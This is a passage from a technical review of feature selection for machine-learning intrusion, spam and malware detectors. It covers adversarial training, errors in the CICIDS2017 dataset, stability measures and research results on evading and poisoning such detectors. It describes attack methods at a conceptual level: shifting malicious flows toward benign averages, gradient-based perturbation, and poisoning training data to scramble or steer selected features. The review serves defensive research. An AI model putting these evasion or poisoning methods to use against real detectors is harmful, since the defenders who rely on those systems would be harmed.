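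| HIKARI21, time | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.32 → 0.30 | 0.09 → 0.05 | 5.48 → 3.18 |
| HIKARI21, selected | 0.04 → 0.02 | 0.14 → 0.12 | 0.21 → 0.19 | 3.24 → 3.12 |
| NewHIKARI, time | 83.40 → 81.94 | 83.68 → 61.76 | 83.63 → 26.99 | 83.57 → 63.05 |
| NewHIKARI, selected | 84.73 → 84.73 | 84.80 → 84.76 | 84.98 → 84.96 | 84.78 → 83.99 |

On CICIDS2017 and its corrected version, adversarial training raised scores under attack far more than the choice of features did. The random forest on CICIDS2017 gained 61 points from selected features alone and 85 from adversarial training alone. On NewHIKARI, XGBoost and LightGBM gained more from selected features, while the random forest and EBM gained more from adversarial training. With both, most models lost less than one point to the attack, but LightGBM with time features still fell from 84% to 27% on NewHIKARI.

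The exception is the random forest on NewCICIDS, which scored 99.48% under attack with time features and 95.48% with selected ones. With the selected features, the attack cut its recall from 99.97% to 91.40%. XGBoost also did 0.15 points worse with selected features on this dataset. Vitorino and colleagues don't explain why selected features did worse here. Chance may account for part of the difference, since they report a single run of each experiment and no measure of spread.

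These gains probably overstate the protection a real detector would get, because A2PM produced both the training copies and the test attack. The experiments show that a model can learn to resist A2PM, but they don't include a second attack method, so the same model could still fail against changes that A2PM would never make.

Adversarial training lowered attack detection on regular traffic in Vitorino and colleagues' experiments, although they conclude that it improved robustness without affecting performance on that traffic. On CICIDS2017 with time features, the random forest's recall on unaltered flows fell from 89% to 74%, and on HIKARI21 the models detected almost no attacks after retraining. False positive rates also fell, from 2.8% to 0.2% for the same random forest, so the retrained models flagged fewer benign flows as well as fewer attacks.

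The way the researchers built the training set may explain this. They describe a second set of the same size as the first, which suggests that it repeats the benign flows unchanged. Suppose 60 malicious flows and 40 benign ones look almost alike. A tree model labels them all malicious, since most of them are. The second set then adds another 40 benign flows to this group, while the changed copies of the malicious flows fall outside it. The group now has 60 malicious and 80 benign flows, so the model labels them all benign. Any group that is between one-half and two-thirds malicious would flip.

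The scores fit this explanation. On CICIDS2017 with time features, the unaltered flows that the retrained models no longer flagged were, on balance, 57–63% malicious. On HIKARI21, XGBoost, LightGBM and EBM had a precision of about 50% before retraining, so nearly everything they flagged lay in groups that would flip. If this is right, the collapse on HIKARI21 has little to do with the difficulty of modern attacks, the reason Vitorino and colleagues suggest. Adjusting the alarm threshold after training might undo much of the collapse.

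A fixed false positive rate would also make it easier to compare the feature sets. After adversarial training on CICIDS2017, the detectors with selected features wrongly flagged 0.77–0.92% of benign flows, compared with 0.18–0.38% for those with time features. On a network with 100,000 benign flows an hour, that is roughly 800–900 false alarms an hour instead of 200–400. Vitorino and colleagues count this as a drawback of the selected features, but the detectors using them also caught at least 96% of the altered attacks, compared with 60–77% for those with time features. Raising the thresholds of the detectors with selected features would have reduced both their false alarms and their recall, and the published scores don't show which feature set would then perform better.

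### Content, not number

One set has 24 features and the other has 26 or 22, so comparing them gives almost no evidence about whether using fewer features helps. Testing this would require a baseline with all 83 features, which Vitorino and colleagues did not include. They nevertheless suggest that a reduced set can be more robust than the full one because the models overfit less.

The closest thing to a baseline is the 2022 experiment, which used 83 features from the same two days of CICIDS2017. An ordinary random forest identified over 99% of the malicious flows at first, lost about 33 percentage points in the first round of the attack, and ended very low. After adversarial training, it kept its initial rate of 99.91% through all 50 rounds. In the later study, the adversarially trained random forest caught 96% of altered attacks with the selected features and 74% with the time features.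 These results are only roughly comparable because the 2022 model had to name the type of attack and had different settings, but they provide no evidence that cutting features made the detector safer.

The better results on CICIDS2017 must come from the eight features that the selected set adds, the six it leaves out, or both. One candidate is the destination port, which an attacker who wants to reach a particular service cannot freely change. The researchers kept it fixed in 2022, and if they did so again, the attack could not alter it. The features selected for NewCICIDS do not include the destination port, and the random forest fell to 1% under attack on that dataset, compared with 61% on CICIDS2017. This comparison is only suggestive, because the flows also differ between the two datasets.

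The 2022 experiments on IoT-23, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, support the same conclusion. Of its 42 features, 34 encode categories, which A2PM can only replace with combinations already present in the data. Even without adversarial training, the random forest still identified about 86% of the malicious flows after 50 rounds.

### Did the units decide the ranking?

Some of the five methods give results that depend on the units of the data. CICIDS2017 records time in microseconds and packet sizes in bytes. If the longest gap between packets is 1 second in half of the flows and 9 seconds in the other half, its mean absolute deviation is 4 seconds, or 4,000,000 in the dataset's units. If payload sizes are split evenly between 100 and 900 bytes, their mean absolute deviation is 400. After the scores are rescaled to sum to 100%, the gap would get 99.99% of the relevance and the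 payload size 0.01%, although both features vary by the same proportion.

The chi-squared score has a similar problem. Vitorino and colleagues print a formula that counts how often a term is present or absent, which suits words in a document. But scikit-learn, the library they used, adds up a feature's values in each class, so converting a duration from seconds to microseconds makes its score a million times larger. Information gain doesn't change with the units.

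The researchers rescaled the methods' scores, but they don't report scaling the data first. With unscaled data, the ranking would strongly favour time features, which do fill most of the lists. But the connection flags, whose values are tiny, appear in all four lists and rank fifth on CICIDS2017. In unscaled data, they could hardly have reached 1% of the mean absolute deviation next to features measured in microseconds. So the researchers either scaled the data or kept features that only some methods scored above 1%, although they also describe disregarding any feature that at least one method scored as negligible. The lists are hard to interpret without knowing which they did.

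### Errors in CICIDS2017 that shape the rankings

Feature rankings depend on the quality of the data, and CICIDS2017 has many errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, traced a large part of them to the way the program CICFlowMeter ends a flow. A TCP connection closes when both sides have sent a packet with the FIN flag, but the program ended the flow at the first such packet. The remaining packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These extra flows make up 25.9% of the dataset.

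Leftover flows contain no attack, yet a classifier can learn to recognise them. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest distinguished the leftovers of different attacks mainly by four features, including forward header length. It separated leftovers from ordinary flows mainly by SYN flag count and mean backward packet size. These features reflect the tools used to stage the attacks. Vitorino and colleagues rank forward header length sixth on CICIDS2017, but it is missing from their list for the corrected version, as one would expect if its importance came from the leftovers.

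The same error can distort the time features. Rosay, Cheval and colleagues, in *Network Intrusion Detection*, found that the last packet of a closed connection can merge with the next connection between the same addresses and ports. The program also failed to end a flow when one side reset the connection. The quiet period between two separate connections can then be recorded as a pause within one flow. Maximum and mean idle time were the two highest-ranked features on CICIDS2017, with 16% of the total relevance together, but ranked fifth and sixth on the corrected version.

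The labels are also flawed, because the dataset's creators labelled flows by address and time window, so a connection from the attacker counted as an attack even if it carried no data. When Engelen and colleagues moved such flows into a separate "attempted" category, the number of botnet flows fell from 2,208 to 738. In the original data, the classifier had learned to identify botnet traffic by its reset packets, which marked failed connections. The correction also led the model to detect Slowhttptest, an attack that sends requests in slow fragments, using relevant features such as the gaps between packets.

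Hulk, a flooding attack, makes up about 86% of the malicious flows in the two days of traffic that Vitorino and colleagues used, so it affects their results most. The tool that produced it was supposed to keep connections to the server open, but it told the server to close them. Engelen and colleagues conclude that this made the attack ineffective and that the Hulk class cannot serve its intended purpose. Vitorino and colleagues' scores on CICIDS2017 therefore mostly measure how well a detector recognises traffic from one faulty tool.

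The program also makes errors in computing individual features. Rosay and colleagues counted 34 miscalculated features and 4 duplicated ones in the published files. They found in the program's code that the forward bulk rate, one of the 24 time features, never updates, while the backward bulk rate updates with every packet, regardless of direction. The code also swaps the counts of SYN and PSH flags, and those of FIN and URG flags. If the original files have the same fault, the "URG" counts that Zhang, Han and colleagues found important for detecting botnets may be counts of FIN flags, which mark the end of a connection.

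*Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* documents misordered and duplicated packets and attacks without a correct label, and *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* covers further errors in CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) manually examined seven highly cited datasets in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* and found design problems. HIKARI21 has other problems. Its creators exported the flows with a different program, Zeek, and some of its features seem to act as record identifiers or to reflect indexing errors, according to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025).

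Several groups have repaired CICIDS2017, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists the main versions. The repairs improve ordinary detection but not robustness. In Vitorino and colleagues' tests with time features, the repairs raised F1 scores on unaltered flows from about 89% to more than 99.7%, but the same detectors still fell below 0.3% under attack.

Most flow-metering tools cut off a long-running flow after a set time. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) points out that CICFlowMeter has no standard rule of this kind, even in its patched form. A detector trained on CICFlowMeter's idle and active times could therefore receive quite different values from the equipment in a real network.

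Vitorino and colleagues themselves distrust the near-perfect scores on the corrected data and suspect that the corrections removed some variety from the attacks. Zaro's results suggest that the attacks in the training and test data are simply very similar. Removing duplicates and flows with conflicting labels took out 18% of the rows, and the tree models still caught nearly every known attack. But when Zaro left one family of attacks out of the training data, a random forest caught on average only 76% of that family's flows, and XGBoost caught 40%. The same models had withstood alterations of known attacks almost perfectly, so robustness to evasion does not guarantee that a model will detect new attacks.

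### A stress test on NetFlow features

Atif and Ali (2026), in *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, used a different dataset and another kind of attack. The dataset, NF-UNSW-NB15-v2, has about 2.39 million flows, 4% of which are attacks. Each flow has 43 features in the style of NetFlow, a common format for traffic records. They removed port numbers and other identifiers, then looked for features that might reveal which machine had produced a flow, such as the time-to-live counter, whose starting value depends on the operating system. Different machines generated the benign traffic and the attacks, so a model could learn to recognise the machine rather than the attack.

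They tried three reduced sets, training XGBoost on this dataset and testing it both on the same network and on CSE-CIC-IDS2018:

| Features kept | F1, same network | F1, other network |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (without time-to-live) | 99.72% | 4.88% |
| 32 (also without packet lengths) | 99.72% | 2.82% |
| 29 (also without server flags and window sizes) | 99.66% | 81.16% |

The three sets score equally well on the same network, so a designer who relied on that score would have had no reason to choose the only one that works elsewhere. The 81% is probably somewhat too high, because Atif and Ali used the scores on the second network to choose the set and then reported the same score as a result.

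They kept the 29 features for their evasion test. The simulated attacker moves each malicious flow x part of the way towards μ, the average of all benign training flows:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εμ, with ε between 0 and 1

If an attack flow has 2 packets and the benign average is 50, a strength of ε = 0.2 gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6, which rounds to 12 packets. Six features, such as the protocol, stay fixed. The other 23 change subject to simple rules, for example that byte counts cannot be negative. The test data contained 15,000 altered attack flows and 15,000 unaltered benign ones.

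Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned to read each flow as a line of text:

| Strength ε | XGBoost, F1 | RoBERTa, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.66% | 99.38% |
| 0.10 | 97.02% | 97.97% |
| 0.15 | 69.17% | 95.52% |
| 0.20 | 61.91% | 96.75% |
| 0.40 | 82.02% | 88.84% |
| 0.50 | 77.20% | 94.48% |
| 0.70 | 65.52% | 92.47% |
| 1.00 | 0.00% | 99.59% |

The false positive rate stayed at 0.57% for XGBoost and 0.81% for RoBERTa at every ε, since the benign flows did not change. XGBoost's recall fell to a low of 45% at ε = 0.20, then partly recovered as ε increased. Atif and Ali suggest this is because different trees switch their votes as the flow crosses different thresholds. An attacker who could choose ε for each flow would get at least 55% of the attacks past XGBoost, since they could use 0.20 for all of them.

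They base no claims on the last row and warn against interpreting it. At ε = 1, every attack flow has become the same benign average, so all 15,000 test flows are identical and the score reflects a single decision. They treat strengths up to 0.70 as valid, though even there the 15,000 attack flows include only about 8,350 distinct ones.

The last row hints at a weakness in the test, though. RoBERTa classified the average benign flow as an attack, but it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of real benign flows. An average of very different flows may not resemble any of them, and RoBERTa may have flagged it for that reason. This could also explain some of RoBERTa's apparent robustness at lower strengths, in which case an attacker who imitated a real benign flow would do better. Atif and Ali also recommend testing attacks that move towards a nearby benign flow.

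The paper calls its results an upper bound on robustness because a real attacker might be unable to produce some of the altered flows. But impossible changes make the simulated attacker stronger than a real one, which lowers the measured robustness. A better reason for the label is that the test uses a single direction of attack, and a cleverer attacker could find easier routes. Since the first effect lowers the scores and the second raises them, the scores are neither an upper nor a lower bound.

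The evasion test used only the 29-feature set, so it cannot show whether removing the other features made XGBoost easier or harder to evade.

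## Do features that stay the same across data splits resist evasion better?

There is little evidence that stable features resist evasion better. Stability measures how consistently a procedure selects the same features, which is separate from how robust the resulting detector is. A procedure that always kept the first 26 columns would be perfectly stable, even if an attacker could change all of them. Any link between stability and robustness has to come from why selections vary and what kinds of features are selected consistently.

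### Why repeated selections differ

Near-duplicate features are one reason the selected features can change between data splits. Suppose mean packet size and average segment size have information gains of 0.280 and 0.279 bits. Chance differences between samples will determine which ranks higher. A filter that scores each feature separately would usually keep both, but the Lasso may keep one in one sample and the other in the next, because giving weight to both improves the fit only slightly.

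Small samples also make feature selection less stable. If 30% of malicious items have some property, the share in a sample of 100 malicious items has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.14 points in a sample of 100,000. Selection from large sets of network flows should therefore be more stable than selection from a few dozen patients' genes.

Even with plenty of data, a small change in score can move a feature across the selection cut-off. If the designer keeps the top 20 features and the 20th and 21st have almost the same score, they will often swap places. The survey *Feature Selection* (2016) notes that many well-known methods are unstable under small changes to the training data.

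Wrappers can magnify these differences. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, points out that forward selection relies on an accuracy estimate that varies with the data split. One different choice at an early step can lead to a very different subset. Kuncheva ran forward selection ten times on a public dataset of 4,601 emails with 57 features, mostly word and character frequencies. The runs agreed more when Kuncheva averaged the estimate for each candidate subset over 100 random splits instead of 10. With 100 splits, all ten runs chose the frequency of the "$" character first, but they agreed less on what to add next.

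### Scoring the agreement

Two feature sets can overlap by chance, especially if they are large. Two random sets of 60 features out of 83 share about 43 on average, or about 57% of their combined features. By this measure, called the Jaccard index, a completely random procedure would look fairly stable.

Kuncheva's index corrects for this. For two sets of k features out of d that share r features, it is

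(rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Two random sets of k features chosen from d share k²/d features on average. The index is the actual overlap minus this number, divided by the largest value that difference can take. It is 1 for identical sets and close to 0 for random ones. For more than two runs, the index is the average over all pairs of runs.

The index requires sets of equal size, which the Lasso and many other methods don't produce. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, proposed a measure without this restriction. For M repeats of the selection, it is

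Φ = 1 − [ (1/d) Σ s_f² ] / [ (k̄/d)(1 − k̄/d) ], with s_f² = M/(M − 1) × p_f(1 − p_f)

Here p_f is the share of repeats that select feature f, and k̄ is the average number of features selected. The variance s_f² is zero if all repeats or none select feature f, and largest if half do. The denominator is the average variance that random selection would produce.

Suppose four repeats on data with ten features select {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B}. C and D each appear in half of the repeats, so each has a variance of 4/3 × 0.25 = 0.33. The other eight features are either always or never selected, so their variance is zero, and the average over all ten is 0.067. The average set has three features, so random selection would give an average variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The stability is therefore 1 − 0.067/0.21 = 0.68.

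Nogueira and colleagues chose the formula to satisfy five requirements:

- It works for sets of different sizes.
- It falls whenever the choice of features varies more.
- Its limits do not depend on the number of features.
- It reaches its maximum when all the sets are identical, and only then.
- Its average is zero for random selection.

They proved that none of 15 earlier measures meets all five. The Jaccard index fails only the last, and Kuncheva's index fails only the first. For sets of equal size, the new measure equals Kuncheva's. It also has an approximate confidence interval, which is useful because a score from ten or twenty repeats is only an estimate. As a rough guide, they suggest reading values below 0.40 as poor, 0.40 to 0.75 as intermediate to good, and above 0.75 as excellent.

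### Two lists from two versions of CICIDS2017

Vitorino and colleagues did not calculate a stability score, but their printed rankings for the original and corrected CICIDS2017 are enough to work one out. Each list has 26 of the 83 features, and the two share 21. Random lists of that length would share about 8. Kuncheva's index is therefore

(21 × 83 − 26²) / (26 × 57) = 1,067 / 1,482 ≈ 0.72

which is near the top of the intermediate band. The same calculation for HIKARI21 and its later version, whose lists share 19 of 22 features, gives 0.81.

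One of the five differences between the CICIDS2017 lists is between two nearly identical features. The original list has the mean segment size of the server's packets, and the corrected list has their mean payload size. If the two count as the same feature, the overlap rises to 22 and the index to 0.78, which is in the excellent band. A score based only on feature names will understate agreement whenever a procedure swaps near-duplicates. Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019) study stability when features are correlated.

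The value of 0.72 measures how much the list changes when someone repairs the data, not when someone draws a new sample. Resampling the original dataset would have reproduced its errors. For example, almost any random sample would contain the leftover flows that forward header size helps a classifier to recognise. Repeated selection on the original data would probably have kept choosing that feature, although it is missing from the corrected list, and this consistency would have raised the stability score.

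Robustness can also differ greatly when the feature lists are similar. The random forest resisted the attack far better on the original data than on the corrected data, although differences between the flows may explain this.

### What a stable selection removes

The argument that stable features resist evasion better starts with useless features. If a classifier fits one, as in Bao and colleagues' made-up dataset, an attacker can change that feature without weakening the attack. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes an example in which adding one irrelevant feature does not reduce accuracy but makes almost every item easy to disguise.

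A selection procedure that requires consistency should drop many such features. The best-known of these procedures is stability selection, which *Measuring the Stability of Learned Features* (2021) describes. It draws many random samples, each half the size of the dataset, and fits a Lasso to each over a range of penalty strengths. At each strength, it records the share of samples in which each feature has a nonzero weight. It keeps the features whose share reaches a chosen threshold at one or more strengths. With 100 samples and a threshold of 60%, it would keep a feature that the Lasso picks in 95 samples at some strength and drop one that the Lasso picks in at most 20 samples at every strength.

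Selecting features that stay the same across data splits removes those with no lasting connection to the label, but it can keep features that are connected to the label and have nothing to do with what makes an item harmful. *A Theoretical Framework* cites an automated search that evaded two PDF malware detectors every time, and attributes this to superficial features, such as whether the file has a long comment section. If most of the malicious files in a collection came from tools that leave long comments, that feature would be predictive in every split.

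The "$" character is an example of a feature that is stable but easy to change. It was the first feature selected in all ten of Kuncheva's runs with the better estimate, yet a spammer can write "dollars" instead.

Requiring consistency can also remove features that would have helped the defender. Suppose three words are nearly interchangeable in spam, and the Lasso picks one of them in each sample, each about a third of the time. None reaches a 60% selection threshold, so stability selection drops all three. Li and Vorobeychik's work on substitution suggests this is risky, because spammers can then use any of the three words freely.

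Another objection is that attackers can more easily guess a stable selection. In the spam experiments of Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who had only a substitute classifier could evade the real filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words, if the attacker knew which words the filter used. With a stable procedure, attackers can find most of the selected features by running the same selection on their own data. When each selection contains 26 of 83 features, the attacker guesses 21 of the 26 correctly if the index between the two selections is 0.72, but only about 12 if it is 0.2. Keeping the selection secret may do little to protect network detectors, because changing the timing of packets also alters related features that the intruder has not guessed.

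### Stable selection under attack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Robusta*, attacked detectors whose features came from stability selection. They compared it with mutual information, the Lasso, a concrete autoencoder (a neural network that learns which features to keep) and their own method, Robusta. They had results for all five methods on two datasets, SpamBase and Isolet. SpamBase is apparently the same email data that Kuncheva used, with 54 of its 57 features. Isolet has 617 features describing recordings of people saying letters of the alphabet. On two image datasets, stability selection had not finished after 12 hours.

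For each feature set, they trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 300 units. The attack was projected gradient descent, which repeats small steps in the direction that most misleads the classifier while keeping the total change within a limit. The limit was 8/255, or about 0.03, on SpamBase and 0.1 on Isolet, where features run from 0 to 1. The attacker did not have the network itself but trained a copy with the same data and settings, then used the altered items against the original. The table gives accuracy on unaltered and on altered items:

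| Selection method | SpamBase: features | Unaltered | Attacked | Isolet: features | Unaltered | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | 22 | 91.7% | 18.1% | 61 | 91.7% | 26.0% |
| Mutual information | 4 | 85.1% | 14.0% | 40 | 59.5% | 23.3% |
| Lasso | 4 | 80.1% | 55.4% | 45 | 76.7% | 42.7% |
| Concrete autoencoder | 4 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 50 | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Robusta | 4 | 77.3% | 68.0% | 40 | 82.0% | 48.0% |

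The figure of 91.7% for stability selection on unaltered Isolet data is probably a copying error, because the study's other calculations imply 93.0%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that stability and robustness may be unrelated, since the underlying selection method does not consider how easily an attacker can exploit a feature. They write that stability selection chose consistent subsets, but they give no stability scores for any method, so readers cannot check whether more stable methods did better or worse.

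The feature sets also differ in size, because the researchers could not get stability selection to return a small one. On SpamBase, it kept 22 features while the others kept 4. Extra features can help a dense attacker like this one, as in the earlier example of four strong and twelve weak features. In the researchers' plots for handwritten digits, accuracy under attack falls as ordinary rankings add more features. The stable set's size may therefore explain some of its weakness.

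The number of features does not fully explain the differences in robustness, however. On SpamBase, the 4 features chosen by mutual information did worse under attack than the 22 stable ones. On Isolet, the stable set was the largest of the five and still did slightly better under attack than the sets from mutual information and the concrete autoencoder. The experiment shows that stable selection can produce a detector that is easy to fool, but not that stability made it easier to fool.

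The SpamBase attack is also unlike real evasion. The features are percentages, such as the share of an email's words that are "receive". If the researchers scaled them by dividing by 100, a change of 0.03 is 3 percentage points, or about six copies of each word in a 200-word email, for all 22 features at once. The attack also seems to alter legitimate mail, since 18% accuracy on a two-way choice is far below guessing. A spammer would change only the spam. The study does not report recall or the false positive rate.

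### How Robusta chooses features

Robusta uses reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards which actions work best. The agent starts with no features. At each step it picks one of six rankings and adds the highest-ranked feature remaining in it. Three rankings use standard scores: mutual information, feature importance in tree classifiers, and a statistic called the F score. Each of the other three averages one of these scores with a robustness score, which is high if a feature contributes little to the change in the classifier's output when an attacker alters the item.

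In a test of the robustness score on images of digits, undoing the attack on the 40 pixels rated most vulnerable corrected the classification of about 90% of the altered images. Undoing it on 40 random pixels corrected only about 50%.

After adding each feature, the program trains a classifier and calculates a loss with two parts. The first is the share of unaltered items that the classifier gets wrong. The second is the share of copies with random noise that it gets wrong despite classifying the originals correctly. The agent earns a larger reward for a lower loss and receives part of the reward after every step so that it learns faster. The search ends when five more features bring no improvement. The method also discards features that raise the loss by 0.05 or more, which removed about two-thirds of the features on SpamBase.

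Random noise is a rough substitute for an attack. Franceschi and colleagues' rule for linear classifiers is that the gap between random and deliberate changes grows with the square root of the number of features. The gap is about three times as large for forty features as for four, so noise should be a better guide to attacks on very small feature sets.

Robusta had the best accuracy under attack in every comparison, leading by up to 22 percentage points on an image dataset and beating the Lasso by 13 points on SpamBase. But its spam filter misjudged 23% of unaltered emails, which is too many for most organisations, while the filter that used stable features misjudged 8%.

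### Adversarial LassoNet

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial LassoNet*, reverse the approach by training with altered inputs, hoping to make the selected features more consistent. They build on LassoNet, a neural network with a direct connection from each feature to the output. A penalty pushes the weights of these connections towards zero. Once a feature's direct weights reach zero, the rest of the network cannot use that feature either, so increasing the penalty removes more features.

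Adversarial LassoNet measures how sensitive the model is at an item x as

S = the largest value of loss(x + r) − loss(x), over all changes r with ‖r‖₂ ≤ ρ

where ρ is the size of the allowed change. Finding the exact maximum takes a lot of computation, so the researchers move x a distance ρ along the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss grows fastest. The increase is then approximately ρ × ‖gradient‖₂. If the gradient for two features is (3, 4) and ρ is 0.1, the change r* is (0.06, 0.08) and the loss rises by about 0.5. The model trains on a mixture of the original and altered items:

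mixed loss = (1 − α) × loss(x) + α × loss(x + r*), with α between 0 and 1

The method affects feature selection indirectly. A model that depends on a sensitive feature now has a higher loss, so training tends to shrink that feature's weights, and the penalty can then remove the feature. The method does not score features for stability, and it chooses the change r* as if every feature were equally easy to alter.

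The tests measure accuracy, accuracy on data that differ from the training data, and how consistent the selection is. None measures resistance to an evasion attack, and none uses intrusion or malware data. The researchers test "robustness" on ColoredMNIST, a set of digit images whose colours match certain labels during training but are unreliable in the test. Accuracy rose from 47.3% (±4.9) for LassoNet to 51.7% (±2.7), a gain about as large as the variation between runs.

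The Jaccard index between the selected feature sets rose from 0.456 to 0.519 on ColoredMNIST and from 0.66 to 0.71 on protein measurements in mice. The ColoredMNIST runs used different random starting weights, so that comparison measures variation from training, not from drawing a new sample. On the protein data, the new method also kept slightly more features (37.6% instead of 34.8%), which raises the overlap expected by chance. Kuncheva's index corrects for this overlap and would rise from about 0.69 to 0.73 if the sets within each method were the same size, so most of the gain remains.

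Training on altered samples can also reduce accuracy when the feature set is small. On a lung cancer dataset with 87 samples and 1,264 features, Adversarial LassoNet reached 76.4% accuracy with 256 features, compared with 62.1% for LassoNet with 272. With about 120 features, Adversarial LassoNet reached only 52.9%, compared with 72.1% for LassoNet. The researchers suggest that the adversarial method had removed features that were predictive but sensitive. Each test set held only about 17 samples, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the reversal suggests a risk for designers who want a feature list that is both short and consistent.

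### No direct test on intrusion or malware data

There appears to be no published experiment that varies the stability of feature selection on network flows or malware and then measures evasion. *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* (2021) reports on the "stability" of malware detectors, but the term there refers to how detectors respond to random noise in the features, not to which features are selected.

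A fair test would compare procedures that select the same number of features from the same data, since Wang and colleagues' results don't separate the effect of stability from the effect of the number of features. Researchers would report a stability score for each procedure over repeated samples, then attack the resulting detectors at a fixed false positive rate. The attacks would need to be limited to changes an intruder or malware author could make, because the main doubt about stable features is that many may be easy to alter.

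Zhang and colleagues suggested studying the link between stability and security as a possible way to avoid simulating attacks on every candidate feature set. If stability predicted security, a designer could estimate security by repeating ordinary feature selection on different samples.

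## Can an attacker change which features are selected?

Yes, an attacker who can add data to the training set can change the selection, because designers also use that data to select features. In an experiment on PDF malware, poisoning less than 5% of the training data made one common selection method choose features almost at random. There is less evidence that attackers can steer the selection towards features that suit them.

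### How attackers reach the training data

Detectors need fresh examples, and many of these come from sources that attackers can influence. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) describes several. Some spam filters learn from emails that users have labelled, so a spammer with an account on the same service can label messages too. Researchers also collect malware with honeypots, which are machines deliberately left with known weaknesses so that malware will infect them. Attackers can influence what the researchers collect by infecting these machines.

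An attacker can also exploit automatic labelling. Many teams label files with antivirus software and treat its verdicts as correct. According to *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026), small edits to a file can reverse the antivirus verdict while barely changing the features that a machine-learning detector uses. The detector then trains on a near-copy of the original file with the wrong label. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) points out that there are too many new samples for defenders to check them all by hand.

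Xiao and colleagues distinguish two aims. An attacker may want to ruin the selection so that the detector makes as many mistakes as possible, or to change it slightly to make later evasion easier, for example by keeping the words their spam relies on out of a filter's vocabulary.

The second aim can require very little poisoned data when two features are almost equally good. In the earlier invented example, "has a long pause" and "has a large reply" both had an information gain of 0.28 bits, and the attacker controlled only the pauses. Adding one flow labelled benign, with a large reply and no long pause, makes the reply slightly less informative. A designer who can keep only one of the two features then chooses the pause. Accuracy on the recorded data hardly changes, so the designer gets no warning that the detector has become easier to evade.

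### Poisoning the Lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net

Xiao and colleagues tested the first aim on three embedded methods, the Lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net. Each fits a linear model by minimising a criterion C, the average squared error plus λ times a penalty on the weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and the elastic net combines this penalty with the Lasso's. Ridge regression rarely sets a weight to exactly zero, so designers who use it for selection keep the features with the largest weights.

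The attacker's problem has two levels. Let D be the clean training data and P the poisoned examples. The attacker looks for

the P that maximises C(w, b; D), where w and b minimise C(w, b; D ∪ P)

The designer's program fits the weights w and the constant b to the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The attacker wants the resulting model to do as badly as possible on the clean data. Every change to a poisoned example changes the fitted weights, so the simulated attack adjusts those examples a little, refits the model, and repeats until the model stops getting worse.

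A few examples can have a large effect if their values are extreme. Suppose a keyword appears once in each of 150 malicious files and never in 150 benign ones. Adding eight files labelled benign, each with 20 copies of the keyword, raises the benign average from 0 to 1.01, almost equal to the malicious average of 1. These eight files make up less than 3% of the data. Xiao and colleagues capped every count at 20 because an attacker could otherwise influence training without limit.

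They used 5,993 malicious and 5,951 benign PDF files, apparently the same collection and 114 keyword counts that Bao and colleagues used later. Each training set had 300 files and each test set 5,000, and they averaged the results over five random draws. They added up to 75 poisoned examples to each training set, making up at most 20% of the enlarged set.

Poisoning at 20% raised the Lasso's classification error from 2% to 20%, and raised the error slightly less for the elastic net and ridge regression. A cruder attack, which copied random training files and reversed their labels, did much less damage.

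The selected features changed much sooner. The researchers used Kuncheva's index to compare the 30 and the 50 keywords with the largest weights before and after poisoning. With less than 5% poisoning, or at most 15 added examples, the Lasso's choice was almost random. Two random lists of 30 would share about 8 keywords, which gives an index of zero, so about 22 of the 30 had changed.

The paper concludes that the attacker "can almost arbitrarily control feature selection", but its experiment shows only that an attacker can scramble the list of selected features. The attack was designed to increase errors, not to put any particular keyword on the list.

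The training sets were also small. If the same percentages held for 300,000 files, an attacker would need to poison about 15,000 of them. The attack chose keyword counts directly, whereas a real attacker needs a file that has those counts and receives the intended label. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026) notes that poisoned rows of features often match no working program.

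### Which selector held up best?

Ridge regression was the most robust, while the index fell fastest for the Lasso and the elastic net. Xiao and colleagues suggest that ridge regression spreads its weights more evenly and keeps more features, which limits the influence of any one example. They add that the Lasso's penalty guards against random variation by accepting some systematic error, which poisoning increases.

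The overlap measure may exaggerate the difference. If the Lasso gave fewer than 30 keywords a nonzero weight, the rest of its top 30 would be keywords tied at zero, in an arbitrary order.

A high stability score on clean data gives little assurance against such an attack, because it measures only how the selection varies with chance differences between samples, while an attacker picks the examples that change the selection most. Repeating the selection on random subsets of poisoned data would not reveal the problem either, because the subsets would usually be poisoned too. If 15 of 315 files are poisoned, a random half contains seven or eight of them on average. Resampling CICIDS2017 would reproduce its errors in the same way.

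### Steering the selection

*On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) simulates an attacker who wants Lasso to select or drop particular features. The attacker sees the whole dataset and can alter its values within a fixed budget. The attack pushes some of Lasso's weights towards zero, enlarges others, and penalises changes to the rest so that the interference is harder to notice.

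They tested the attack on real data, with a Lasso that predicted the octane rating of 60 gasoline samples from measurements at 401 wavelengths. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths, left two others nearly unchanged, and brought in two that the Lasso had not used. On the test samples, the share of variation the model explained fell from 0.979 to 0.694.

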